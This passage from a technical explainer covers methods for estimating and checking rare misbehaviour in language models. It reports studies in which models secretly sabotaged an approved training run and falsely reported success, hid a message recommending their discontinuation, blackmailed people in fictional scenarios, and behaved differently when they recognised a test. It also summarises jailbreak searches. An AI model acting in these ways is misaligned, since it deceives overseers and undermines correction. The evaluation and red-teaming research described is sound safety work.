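For the humanoid, retrying the starting positions that had caused falls during training typically took about 10,000 runs to find a fall, so the predictor had learned something more general than a list of old failures.

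These speed-ups are for finding one failure, which requires only one dangerous region. A frequency estimate has to account for all of them. To estimate the frequency, Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions from the reference distribution and accepted each with probability √f(x). They ran the agent on the accepted ones and calculated

estimate = Z × (1/n) × Σ C/√f(x)

where C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f(x) over a large number of starting conditions that need no test run. If f is too high by the same factor everywhere, the error cancels out, so the predictor only has to get the relative risks right. With this method, the cost of a reliable estimate for the humanoid fell from more than the cost of training to a practical budget.

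A language model developer could train a similar predictor on earlier versions of a model that misbehave more often. This relies on the final model failing in related ways. It would work poorly for a failure that appears only late in training, because the predictor would have no examples of it.

### How hard it is to imitate a model's rare responses

The same correction works for responses to a fixed prompt. Like the propensity bound, it uses samples from a second model that misbehaves readily. It estimates the elicitation probability itself, whereas the propensity bound gives only a lower bound. The estimate is accurate only if the second model misbehaves in the same ways as the target.

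*PosteriorBench*, which Xun and colleagues published in November 2026, measures how well current methods meet that condition. The team labelled the billion Qwen3.5-0.8B responses described earlier, so they know the true rates and have hundreds of real examples of even the rare behaviours. Each of the benchmark's 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a behaviour that a simple text rule can detect, such as swearing or repeating a word three times in a row. The rates range from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

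For each task, a method has to build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. Xun and colleagues then compare the sampler's hits with the target's real ones, using the forward KL divergence

KL = average of ln[p_S(y)/q_S(y)]

where p_S(y) and q_S(y) are the probabilities of y among the target's hits and the sampler's hits, and the average is over the target's hits. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows when the sampler neglects responses that the target really gives. The number of samples needed for an accurate frequency is roughly

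e^KL / (the sampler's hit rate)

With a hit rate of 10%, a KL of 5 requires about 1,500 samples and a KL of 10 about 220,000.

A sampler can have a high hit rate and still be a poor proposal. When the target swears while explaining "get sandbagged", it usually gives a normal definition with a swear word in it. A sampler whose system prompt encouraged swearing produced an insult followed by nonsense. Both responses count as hits, but the target would almost never write the second, so it barely helps the tester estimate how often the target swears.

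The methods that used the least compute either add a system prompt, often written by another language model, or shift the target model's activations in a chosen direction. They stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, where one inference means generating or scoring one response, and their hits still differed greatly from the real ones. Fine-tuning the target model on its own real hits kept improving and caught up after about a million inferences. None of five training methods from earlier work clearly beat this simple approach with the same compute.

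Xun and colleagues also used 960 responses from each sampler to estimate the true rate. The best methods based on system prompts were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning with its largest budget, about 4 million inferences, reduced the typical error to a factor of four. Most poor samplers gave estimates that were too low, as in the example of the troublesome subject. For samplers that needed fewer than 960 responses according to the formula above, the median estimate was only about 7% too low.

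Counting would have been a better use of that budget if the only goal were to measure frequency. Four million ordinary samples would contain about 40 hits even on the rarest task, which gives a relative error of about 16%. Building a sampler makes more sense when the tester also wants a steady supply of examples, or when the behaviour is much rarer than 1 in 100,000. But fine-tuning on real hits gets harder as the behaviour gets rarer, because the hits come from ordinary sampling.

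The results may be worse for the behaviours that matter most. Xun and colleagues tested two such behaviours from WeirdChat on the same small model, with longer responses and a language model as judge. One was direct encouragement of suicide, which occurred in about 1 in 4,500 responses to a question about succeeding in life. Every method matched the real responses less closely than on the main tasks, partly because differences add up over a longer response. Explicitly instructing the model to encourage suicide never achieved the 10% hit rate.

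Blending the sampler's word probabilities with the original model's for the first part of a response, then letting the original model finish it, takes little extra compute and brought the hits closer to the real ones for every method tested. Some difference remained, and Xun and colleagues regard the problem as open.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't need a proposal or any probabilities from the target. It needs a graded score. The tester sets a series of thresholds and treats the rare behaviour as the last of them. If F_1 is the event of passing the first threshold, F_2 the second, and so on up to F_m, then

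P(F_m) = P(F_1) × P(F_2 | F_1) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1))

Each factor is the chance that an input that has passed one threshold also passes the next. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes four steps of 1 in 10 each, and a few hundred tests are enough to estimate the probability of each step.

RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, uses this to estimate how often a model's response is extremely long. Its prompts are the short, mostly meaningless strings described earlier. For each prompt, it draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into text using a small model's vocabulary. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, so the search can move in small steps.

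In September 2026, the team ran RareTrap on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, to estimate the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The run had four levels:

| Level | New tests | Result | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | The longest tenth of responses reached 878 tokens | 0.1 |
| 2 | 900 | The longest tenth reached 1,719 tokens | 0.01 |
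| 3 | 900 | The longest tenth reached 8,118 tokens | 0.001 |
| 4 | 900 | 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens | 0.000335 |

At the first level, RareTrap tested 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses. It then started a nine-step random walk from each. At each step it altered the 200 numbers in a way that preserves their normal distribution, then ran the new prompt. If the response was still at least 878 tokens long, the walk moved to the new prompt. Otherwise it stayed at the current one. Together with the starting prompts, this gave 1,000 samples from the part of the distribution above 878 tokens. RareTrap then took the tenth of those with the longest responses and repeated the process.

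The final estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 tests. Direct sampling with the same number of tests would produce about one hit on average, with a 29% chance of none. Direct sampling would need about 300,000 tests to reach a relative error of 10%.

Comparing 300,000 with 3,700 exaggerates the saving, because RareTrap's error is larger than 10%. Its relative error would be about 17% even if all the samples at each level were independent, and direct sampling could match that with roughly 100,000 tests. The saving is therefore 28-fold at most. The true saving is smaller because the samples aren't independent, since each walk moves in small steps from its starting prompt. It would still be substantial for a tester who pays for every response.

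The team checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases, two for long responses and two for repetitive ones, running it five times in each. The average of the five runs fell within direct sampling's 95% interval in all four cases, as did most of the individual runs. The checks all used open-weight models, so they support the general method but don't confirm the Claude figure. The team also doesn't claim that the method is accurate for events much rarer than those it checked.

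Tied scores can bias the estimate. In one test on Qwen3-14B with fewer random numbers per prompt, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens. The second level had made no progress, but it would still have multiplied the final estimate by 0.1, making it ten times too low. The paper gives no estimate for that run.

A more general weakness is that the method needs a score that leads towards the behaviour. Response length works fairly well for finding very long responses, because a response must pass 8,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000. Gloominess might not work for finding encouragement of self-harm. If it doesn't, the search will discard most of the dangerous prompts early and the estimate will be too low.

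### How the reference distribution changes the answer

The figure of 3.35 in 10,000 applies only to RareTrap's artificial prompts, which depend on the small model used to turn the numbers into text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* reports that changing this small model alone changed the estimates for open-weight models by up to two orders of magnitude. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a very long response was 54.5% when the model's own vocabulary shaped the prompts and 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B's did.

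The estimated rate also depends on prompt length. When Qwen3-0.6B shaped the prompts, Qwen3-14B's estimated rate of very long responses fell from about 1% to 0.09% as the prompts grew from 20 to 80 tokens.

Comparing models is more useful, because all of them can be tested on the same distribution of prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B shaping the prompts, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the probability was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have seen no answer.

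The estimate for Claude describes the model together with its provider's safety filter. The filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, but only about 30% of those in the fourth level, since a blocked prompt can't produce a long response. The paper presents all these probabilities as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as forecasts of what users will encounter.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

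A developer may want to know about inputs too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from these inputs by measuring how likely each of a few hundred or a thousand inputs is to elicit the behaviour, then extrapolating from the highest probabilities.

They first convert each elicitation probability to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln e(x))

which rises as e(x) rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs with a score above ψ. The key assumption is that, for high enough scores,

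ln S(ψ) = a × ψ + b

for some constants a and b. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line.

In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln e for the riskiest input expected among them by a constant factor. This factor is 0.75 in the table's invented example.

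| Share of inputs | Their elicitation probability is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 in 1,000 | Forecast |

In this case, a thousand tests with one response each would almost certainly fail to produce the behaviour, but according to the forecast, some users of a widely deployed model could get it fairly easily.

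Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs to predict results for up to 90,000 inputs, or up to 500,000 for the overall risk. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows their average errors, converted from logarithms to factors.

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
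|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of inputs above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one hit, from 1,000 inputs | 20 times | 320 times |

A minority of very bad forecasts raises the average error to 50 times, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. That share was 86% when 900 inputs were used to forecast for 90,000. The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are a safety risk because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

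Most of these tests used the calculated probability of one specific response. The team also ran a smaller test that sampled 100 to 500 responses per input from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many were both harmful and useful. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But this test covered more common behaviours, because 500 samples can't measure an elicitation probability of one in a million.

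The forecasts can also guide how a search spends its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap red-teaming model and fewer from an expensive one. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

Extrapolation assumes that the riskiest inputs in a large deployment are more extreme versions of the riskiest ones in the sample, which isn't always true. If 1 input in 100,000 contains a phrase that triggers the behaviour every time, and every other input is far less likely to trigger it, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss the inputs with the phrase and the forecast will be too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to reach the true tail, and that they didn't test what happens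 when users' inputs change. An adaptive search could find the phrase but wouldn't show how often users type it.

### Counting in simulated deployments

OpenAI's deployment simulation resamples replies to real ChatGPT conversations and counts the bad ones, without any adaptive search. Its reference distribution is therefore close to the one developers care about. Williams and colleagues could also check their estimates against what happened after release, which isn't possible in most rare-event studies.

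OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, made before the real figures were seen, and similar retrospective predictions for earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset for which Challenging Prompts also gave predictions, the simulation was right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%.

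A simpler baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, was harder to beat. It gave worse predictions than the simulation for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did about as well overall. Many rates had barely changed, but among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight. The simulation is therefore mainly useful for detecting changes, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

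The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues found this by running GPT-5.4 again on its own real conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

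Copying the environment is harder for agents, whose next step may depend on files, websites and hundreds of earlier tool calls. The team used a language model to simulate the results of those calls in coding tasks. At first, another model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access raised that rate to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the other model could not tell the two apart.

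Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This increase is small compared with RareTrap's shifts of up to two orders of magnitude, which suggests that an imperfect sample of real conversations gives a much better estimate of frequency than precise measurement on artificial prompts.

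A behaviour's real frequency can change over time. For the typical behaviour Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI updated system prompts. A rate may change by more than 10% before a developer has finished measuring it to that precision.

The method's main limit is the number of conversations needed to count rare behaviours directly. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends red teaming and other targeted tests for those. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by over-sampling the kinds of conversation most likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for the over-sampling. That would be importance sampling with real conversations as the reference distribution, and a search could help by showing which kinds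 to over-sample. The correction could not account for failures that depend on a new tool or ability if no earlier conversation would lead the model to use it.

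## Checking that a discovered behaviour is real and general

A search returns the inputs that scored highest, and some inputs score high for reasons that won't recur. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. A search can overfit in the same way, and the check that exposes this depends on what the search exploited.

| What the search may have exploited | Check that exposes it |
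|---|---|
| Chance in the sampled responses | Sample fresh responses to the same prompt |
| Errors in the surrogate | Run the prompt on the real target |
| The exact wording | Try paraphrases and similar prompts |
| Quirks of one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) | Run the prompt on other checkpoints |

It can also exploit errors in the judge, so someone has to read the transcripts too.

New responses from the real target show whether a behaviour is real, while paraphrases and other checkpoints show how general it is. A behaviour that only one wording triggers is still real, but it should be handled differently from one that appears across a whole subject.

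### Lucky prompts and lucky predictions

Suppose a tester samples ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and every prompt has the same true elicitation probability of 5%. Chance will still make some prompts look much worse than others:

| Hits in ten responses | Apparent rate | Expected number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 599 |
| 1 | 10% | 315 |
| 2 | 20% | 75 |
| 3 | 30% | 10 |
| 4 or more | 40% or more | 1 |

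The prompt in the last row looks like a discovery because of selection bias. A hundred fresh responses to it will contain about five hits. Economists call this bias the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

The curse also inflates the measured rates of real discoveries. If ten of the 1,000 prompts have a true rate of 40%, about six of them will produce at least four hits, along with about one of the others. Most of the selected prompts are then real discoveries, but the six will average about 50% in the original sample.

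If the tester samples twenty fresh responses per prompt and keeps only prompts with at least five hits, about 95% of prompts with a 40% hit rate will pass, but only 0.3% of those with a 5% hit rate will. However, dropping the prompts that fail is another round of selection, so the retest will also slightly overestimate the hit rates of the prompts that pass. A tester who wants to publish a rate needs to measure it on a further batch of responses that isn't used to choose prompts.

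The bias also grows with the number of prompts tried. If 100,000 prompts each had a 5% hit rate, about six would produce five or more hits. If a report describes only the winning prompts and not how many were tried, readers can't judge how impressive they are.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reran scenarios they had found by searching. In one, an agent at an AI lab has objected to a training run its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly made the run load zeros in place of the approved data, then reported that the run had completed successfully. In 20 trials of the fixed scenario, Gemini interfered 19 times, 11 of them secretly. The 95% interval for the rate of secret interference works out at about 34% to 74%, so the behaviour was not a one-off, but 20 trials give only a rough estimate of how often it happens.

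Selection also inflates a surrogate's top predictions. Suppose 10,000 untested prompts all have a true elicitation probability of 20%, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest prediction will be about 39%. With only 100 prompts it would be about 33%, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate larger. Only testing on the real target can reveal the gap, as when mouse neurons gave 75% of the maximum response instead of the predicted 85%.

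### Paraphrases and neighbouring prompts

A paraphrase changes the words of a prompt but keeps its meaning. If ten paraphrases trigger the behaviour about as often as the original, the exact wording isn't the cause. If none of them do, the behaviour depends on something the paraphrases removed, such as a phrase or a layout.

The tester should report a rate for each paraphrase, because an average can hide large differences. If three out of ten paraphrases trigger the behaviour every time and the others never do, comparing the two groups may show which differences in wording matter.

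A tester should choose the full list of paraphrases before seeing any results, because rewording a prompt until a version works is another search. If all ten paraphrases on a list chosen this way work, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 74% of paraphrases from the same source would. A person or a different model should write the paraphrases, since the searcher's own rewordings may reflect its habits.

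A neighbouring prompt changes one feature of the content, such as the subject, the language or the person asking. Even features that seem incidental can matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The Anthropic team suspects that safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character more than to AI characters in general. A tester who used only one name would have missed this difference and measured a rate that applied only to that name.

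Narrow triggers can still be dangerous. If a popular website tells people to paste a certain prompt into a chatbot, it may not matter whether other wordings cause the same behaviour.

### Other checkpoints and other models

If a behaviour appears in one checkpoint but not in those saved just before and after it, it may be a passing accident of training. If it appears in every checkpoint from a certain point onwards, the developer can look for what changed then. Either way, the behaviour matters if users will get the affected checkpoint.

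Testing prompts on unrelated models shows whether many models are likely to share the cause. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which introduced the grid-based search described earlier, tried the prompts found for each model on the others. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded, counting a success if any of four responses was unsafe.

| Search target | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
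|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% |

On average, prompts worked about half as often on a new model as on the one they were found against. Prompts found against the two Llama models, which were harder to attack, transferred best. Whether two models were related predicted transfer poorly. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, but prompts found against Vicuna worked 93% of the time on Mistral and only 3% on Llama 2. Transfer also depends on the search method. According to *AutoRed* (2025), prompts from the CodeC attack do well on Qwen models and poorly on others, while AutoRed's own prompts transfer to models from several companies.

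These prompts can't be used to rank the models fairly, because the model that a search targets will usually look worse than the rest. Llama 2 looks the least safe of the four on the prompts in the top row, but the safest on those in every other row. Lynch and colleagues give a similar warning about their sabotage scenario. Ten of the other models showed no secret interference in 200 runs in total, but the team had developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different version might have brought out the same behaviour in another model.

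### Circular analysis

An analysis is circular when it uses the same data to select an effect and to measure it. Neuroscientists argued about this in the late 2000s. A brain scan measures activity at tens of thousands of locations, so researchers often picked the locations that responded most strongly and then reported how strong the response was there. *The Failure of Blobology* recounts that Ed Vul, a student working with the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, noticed suspiciously high correlations in published work, including one between brain activity and how fast people walked out of the scanner room.

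In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this practice double dipping. They applied widely used analyses to pure noise and found spurious effects. A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how double dipping can distort even a comparison that seems unrelated to the selection. The simulated brain responds equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. The researcher selects the locations where the response to A most exceeds the response to D. In those locations, the response to A appears significantly higher than the response to B. Noise that raised the measurement of A made a location more likely to be selected, and the same noise inflates A in the comparison with B. The difference disappears when the researcher uses separate data to select the locations.

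Researchers can also avoid selection by reporting every location and correcting for the number of tests. A tester can similarly publish the results for every prompt, which is practical for a list of 1,000.

Testers of language models risk a form of circular analysis that sampling new responses can't fix. Suppose a tester wants to know whether threatening to shut a model down makes it misbehave. They write a scenario that includes the threat and reword it until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour stops.

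This may not be evidence of self-preservation, even though it looks like it. Suppose the threat has no effect on average, and any version of the scenario has a 10% chance of triggering misbehaviour because of accidents of wording. The tester has selected a wording that triggers misbehaviour when the threat is included. Removing the threat creates a new version, which has only a 10% chance of triggering it. Fresh responses will reproduce the difference every time, because each version behaves consistently.

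Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute faced this problem in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They studied how 12 features of a situation affect unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that people would disapprove of. The features included threats to the AI, conflicts between its goals and people's, and the date. In one environment, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. At first the team typically saw no misbehaviour, so they had to rework the environments to produce some.

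As precautions, they tried each change on random combinations of the 12 features, instead of the combination most likely to cause misbehaviour, and on randomly chosen models. They kept changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour. With random combinations, about half the trials in the shutdown example would omit the threat, so the chosen wording would no longer favour the version that includes it.

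The main experiment also set every feature at random. It collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments, and the team fitted the equation

odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12))

where b is the starting level for that model and environment, F_1 to F_12 are the features, and each c is the effect of one feature. The equation measures effects as ratios of odds, so it treats a rise from 1% to 2% as about the same size as a rise from 5% to 10%.

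Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and people's, had a significant effect in many of the 253 pairings of model and environment. In 92% of those cases it increased misbehaviour, as the team had predicted. This consistency is good evidence of a general tendency, because a quirk of one scenario would be unlikely to recur in so many pairings. The precautions make the comparisons more reliable but not the overall rates of misbehaviour, because Järviniemi and colleagues still designed the environments to produce it. They say it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural situations.

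*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes another kind of circularity, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. A tester could make the same mistake by reporting that questions about Chinese history make a model switch to Chinese, when any question containing Chinese characters has that effect. The tester would catch this by trying similar prompts on other subjects, with and without Chinese characters.

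### A holdout set that testers can reuse

Testers usually guard against double dipping with a holdout set, which is data set aside to check the final result. Fresh responses from a language model are usually inexpensive enough to use for this, but human labels often aren't. Suppose a team has 2,000 transcripts labelled by experts and uses half of them to revise a judge's rubric. If the team checks every revision on the other half and keeps the changes that help, it will gradually fit the rubric to those transcripts too.

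Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how misleading a reused holdout set can be. They simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets. It appeared over 63% accurate, even on the holdout set, because they had also used that set to choose the attributes.

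Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives away as little as possible about the holdout set. For each question, such as how often a rubric agrees with the experts, it does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
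4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, Thresholdout will usually return 93% for a rubric that scores 93% on the training set and 91% on the holdout set, so the team learns only that the two scores are close. For a rubric that scores 97% and 88%, it will return a score near 88%, which uses one unit of the budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%.

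Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer will be close to the true average for the population. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The holdout items are independent draws from the population that the answers are meant to describe.
- Each question asks for the average of a score that lies between 0 and 1 and depends on one item at a time.
- The tester sees the holdout set only through the algorithm.
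- The number of questions on which the training average is badly wrong stays below the budget.
- The holdout set is large enough for the number of questions and the budget.

Prompts from an adaptive search can't serve as holdout items because they aren't independent draws. The guarantee also covers only the population the holdout items came from, so it can't show that a finding will hold for other wordings or models.

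The size requirement is the hardest to meet. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, errors of at most 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout items. A separate set of 530 items for each question would give the same assurance with 530,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used less noise in their simulation. Thresholdout is a sensible way to protect scarce labels, but a team with a realistic number of labels can't rely on the theorem.

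The budget can grow no faster than roughly the square of the holdout set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this as a limitation and proposes a method that can test a wider class of hypotheses.

### Repairs that remove only the known cases

Developers often train a model to respond well to the prompts that a search has found. Retesting those prompts can make a useless repair look successful. In the earlier example, the prompt with an apparent rate of 40% would fall to about 5% on a retest even if the training had done nothing. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the same error in studies of neurons. If researchers group neurons by how active they were before a treatment, the least active ones tend to become more active afterwards, even if the treatment has no effect. Developers can rule out this error by also sampling fresh responses to the same prompts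 from the unrepaired model.

A repair that removes the known cases may leave the wider behaviour in place. Rainbow Teaming trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts its searches had found. On 300 held-out prompts, also found by searching the unrepaired model, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. In a new search against the repaired model, 39% of the final prompts succeeded. The repair helped, but far less than the held-out prompts suggested.

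*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Its method, PCAP, runs several searches in parallel, each writing prompts as a different character, such as a doctor or a student. The researchers trained three models to refuse 300 successful prompts, then tested them on 400 harmful prompts from a separate benchmark. The models recognised 26% to 36% of these before the training and 96% to 100% afterwards.

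The team then reran PCAP. With IBM's Granite 3.3 8B as both searcher and target, the share of harmful requests for which PCAP found a working prompt fell from 100% to 33.7%, and the average number of attempts per request rose from 85 to 433. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate barely fell, but the search needed two to four times as many attempts.

Even if a model refuses 96% of harmful prompts, almost every repeated search can find one that it answers. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 85 attempts will succeed 97% of the time. Repeated search measures whether a persistent user can find a prompt that works, which is different from the single-prompt success rate that a fixed test measures.

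Kutasov and colleagues studied repairs for a more serious problem. In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The team trained it on scenarios built like the tests, in which the AI behaved well, and measured the average rate of misbehaviour on the tests:

| Training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour | 15% |
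| The same kind of scenario, with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same approach, with about three times as much data | about 1% |

However, training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. It matched the best result in the table with about 1/28 of the data, and also improved behaviour in the audits. These conversations were very different from the tests, so the improvement is less likely to be specific to the tests.

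### Searching again with a different searcher

A developer who repairs a model and then repeats the same search may test only for weaknesses that the search is good at finding. Morasso and colleagues compared PCAP with TAP, the single search on which it builds, using 50 harmful requests and the open model GPT-OSS 120B as the target. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the prompts, TAP succeeded on 58% of the requests and PCAP on 97%. A developer who had only TAP might have concluded that the model was safe against the other 42%. PCAP used more attempts per request (90 versus TAP's 56), which may explain some of the difference. When only the model writing the prompts was changed, TAP's success rate ranged from 41% to 94%.

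Searchers also tend to reuse the same tactics. TAP relied heavily on role-play, so training a model on its results would mostly teach the model to resist role-play. Trained searchers can also become too specialised to their training goals. Padmakumar and colleagues got the best results on those goals after three passes through the data, but success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

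A repair should be tested with a held-out searcher, one that played no part in finding the original failures or training the repair. It should use a different method and a different language model, and ideally a different judge. Padmakumar and colleagues scored their searcher on unfamiliar goals with detectors from the testing tool garak, instead of the judge that had rewarded it during training. A searcher that had learned only to get high scores from its original judge would do badly on this test. Once a developer trains on a held-out searcher's results, that searcher is no longer held out, and the next repair needs a new one.

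Repeated rounds of search and repair may not eliminate failures. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a searcher trained at large scale by self-play, whose final version still had some success against every model it had trained against. The searcher wrote simple prompts early in training, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and much more elaborate ones later. Prompts saved from an early round would therefore be a weak test of a later model.

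### Scenarios that a model can recognise as tests

A behaviour can pass all these checks and still occur only in tests. Many searches use invented companies, simulated colleagues and convenient opportunities for wrongdoing. A model may behave better than usual if it recognises such a scenario as a test, or worse if it treats it as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude took their blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction.

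Current models are good at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous version. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If both figures apply to the same kind of test, and the model never mentions a test it hasn't recognised, then discarding the transcripts that mention a test would only lower the share in which it recognised the test from 80% to about 79%.

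The effect on behaviour is harder to predict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, researchers altered models' internal activations to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction varied between models. Adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning also changed how often it took covert actions. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation.

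In 12 of the 20 runs of the sabotage scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the data are compatible with suspicion of a test making secret interference either much more or much less likely. The team chose its main example from the runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but acknowledges that the model could still have recognised the test without saying so.

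Testers can vary the signs that a model is being tested to see whether they affect its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a conflict of goals made Claude 4.5 models more likely to mention being tested, at most doubling the odds. They also found that using a label for the model's reasoning that is common in published tests of AI behaviour slightly changed how the most capable models behaved. This suggests that models can learn to associate such details with tests.

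If a behaviour continues when the scenario uses real code, documents and tools, the model's recognition of the test is less likely to explain it. Making simulated coding tasks more realistic had no significant effect on cheating in an Anthropic study described earlier, but other behaviours may respond differently. With white-box access, a tester can also shift the model's activations towards those it has in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that this reduced the use of type hints in a model trained to add them to its Python code only during tests.

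Publishing a scenario creates a related problem, because later models may learn about it during training and pass the test for that reason. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

A behaviour's rate in an artificial scenario is weak evidence of its rate in real use. If the model probably recognised the test, failing to find the behaviour is also weak evidence that it is absent.

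### A verification procedure

This order puts the cheap checks first, so that the expensive ones run on fewer candidates.

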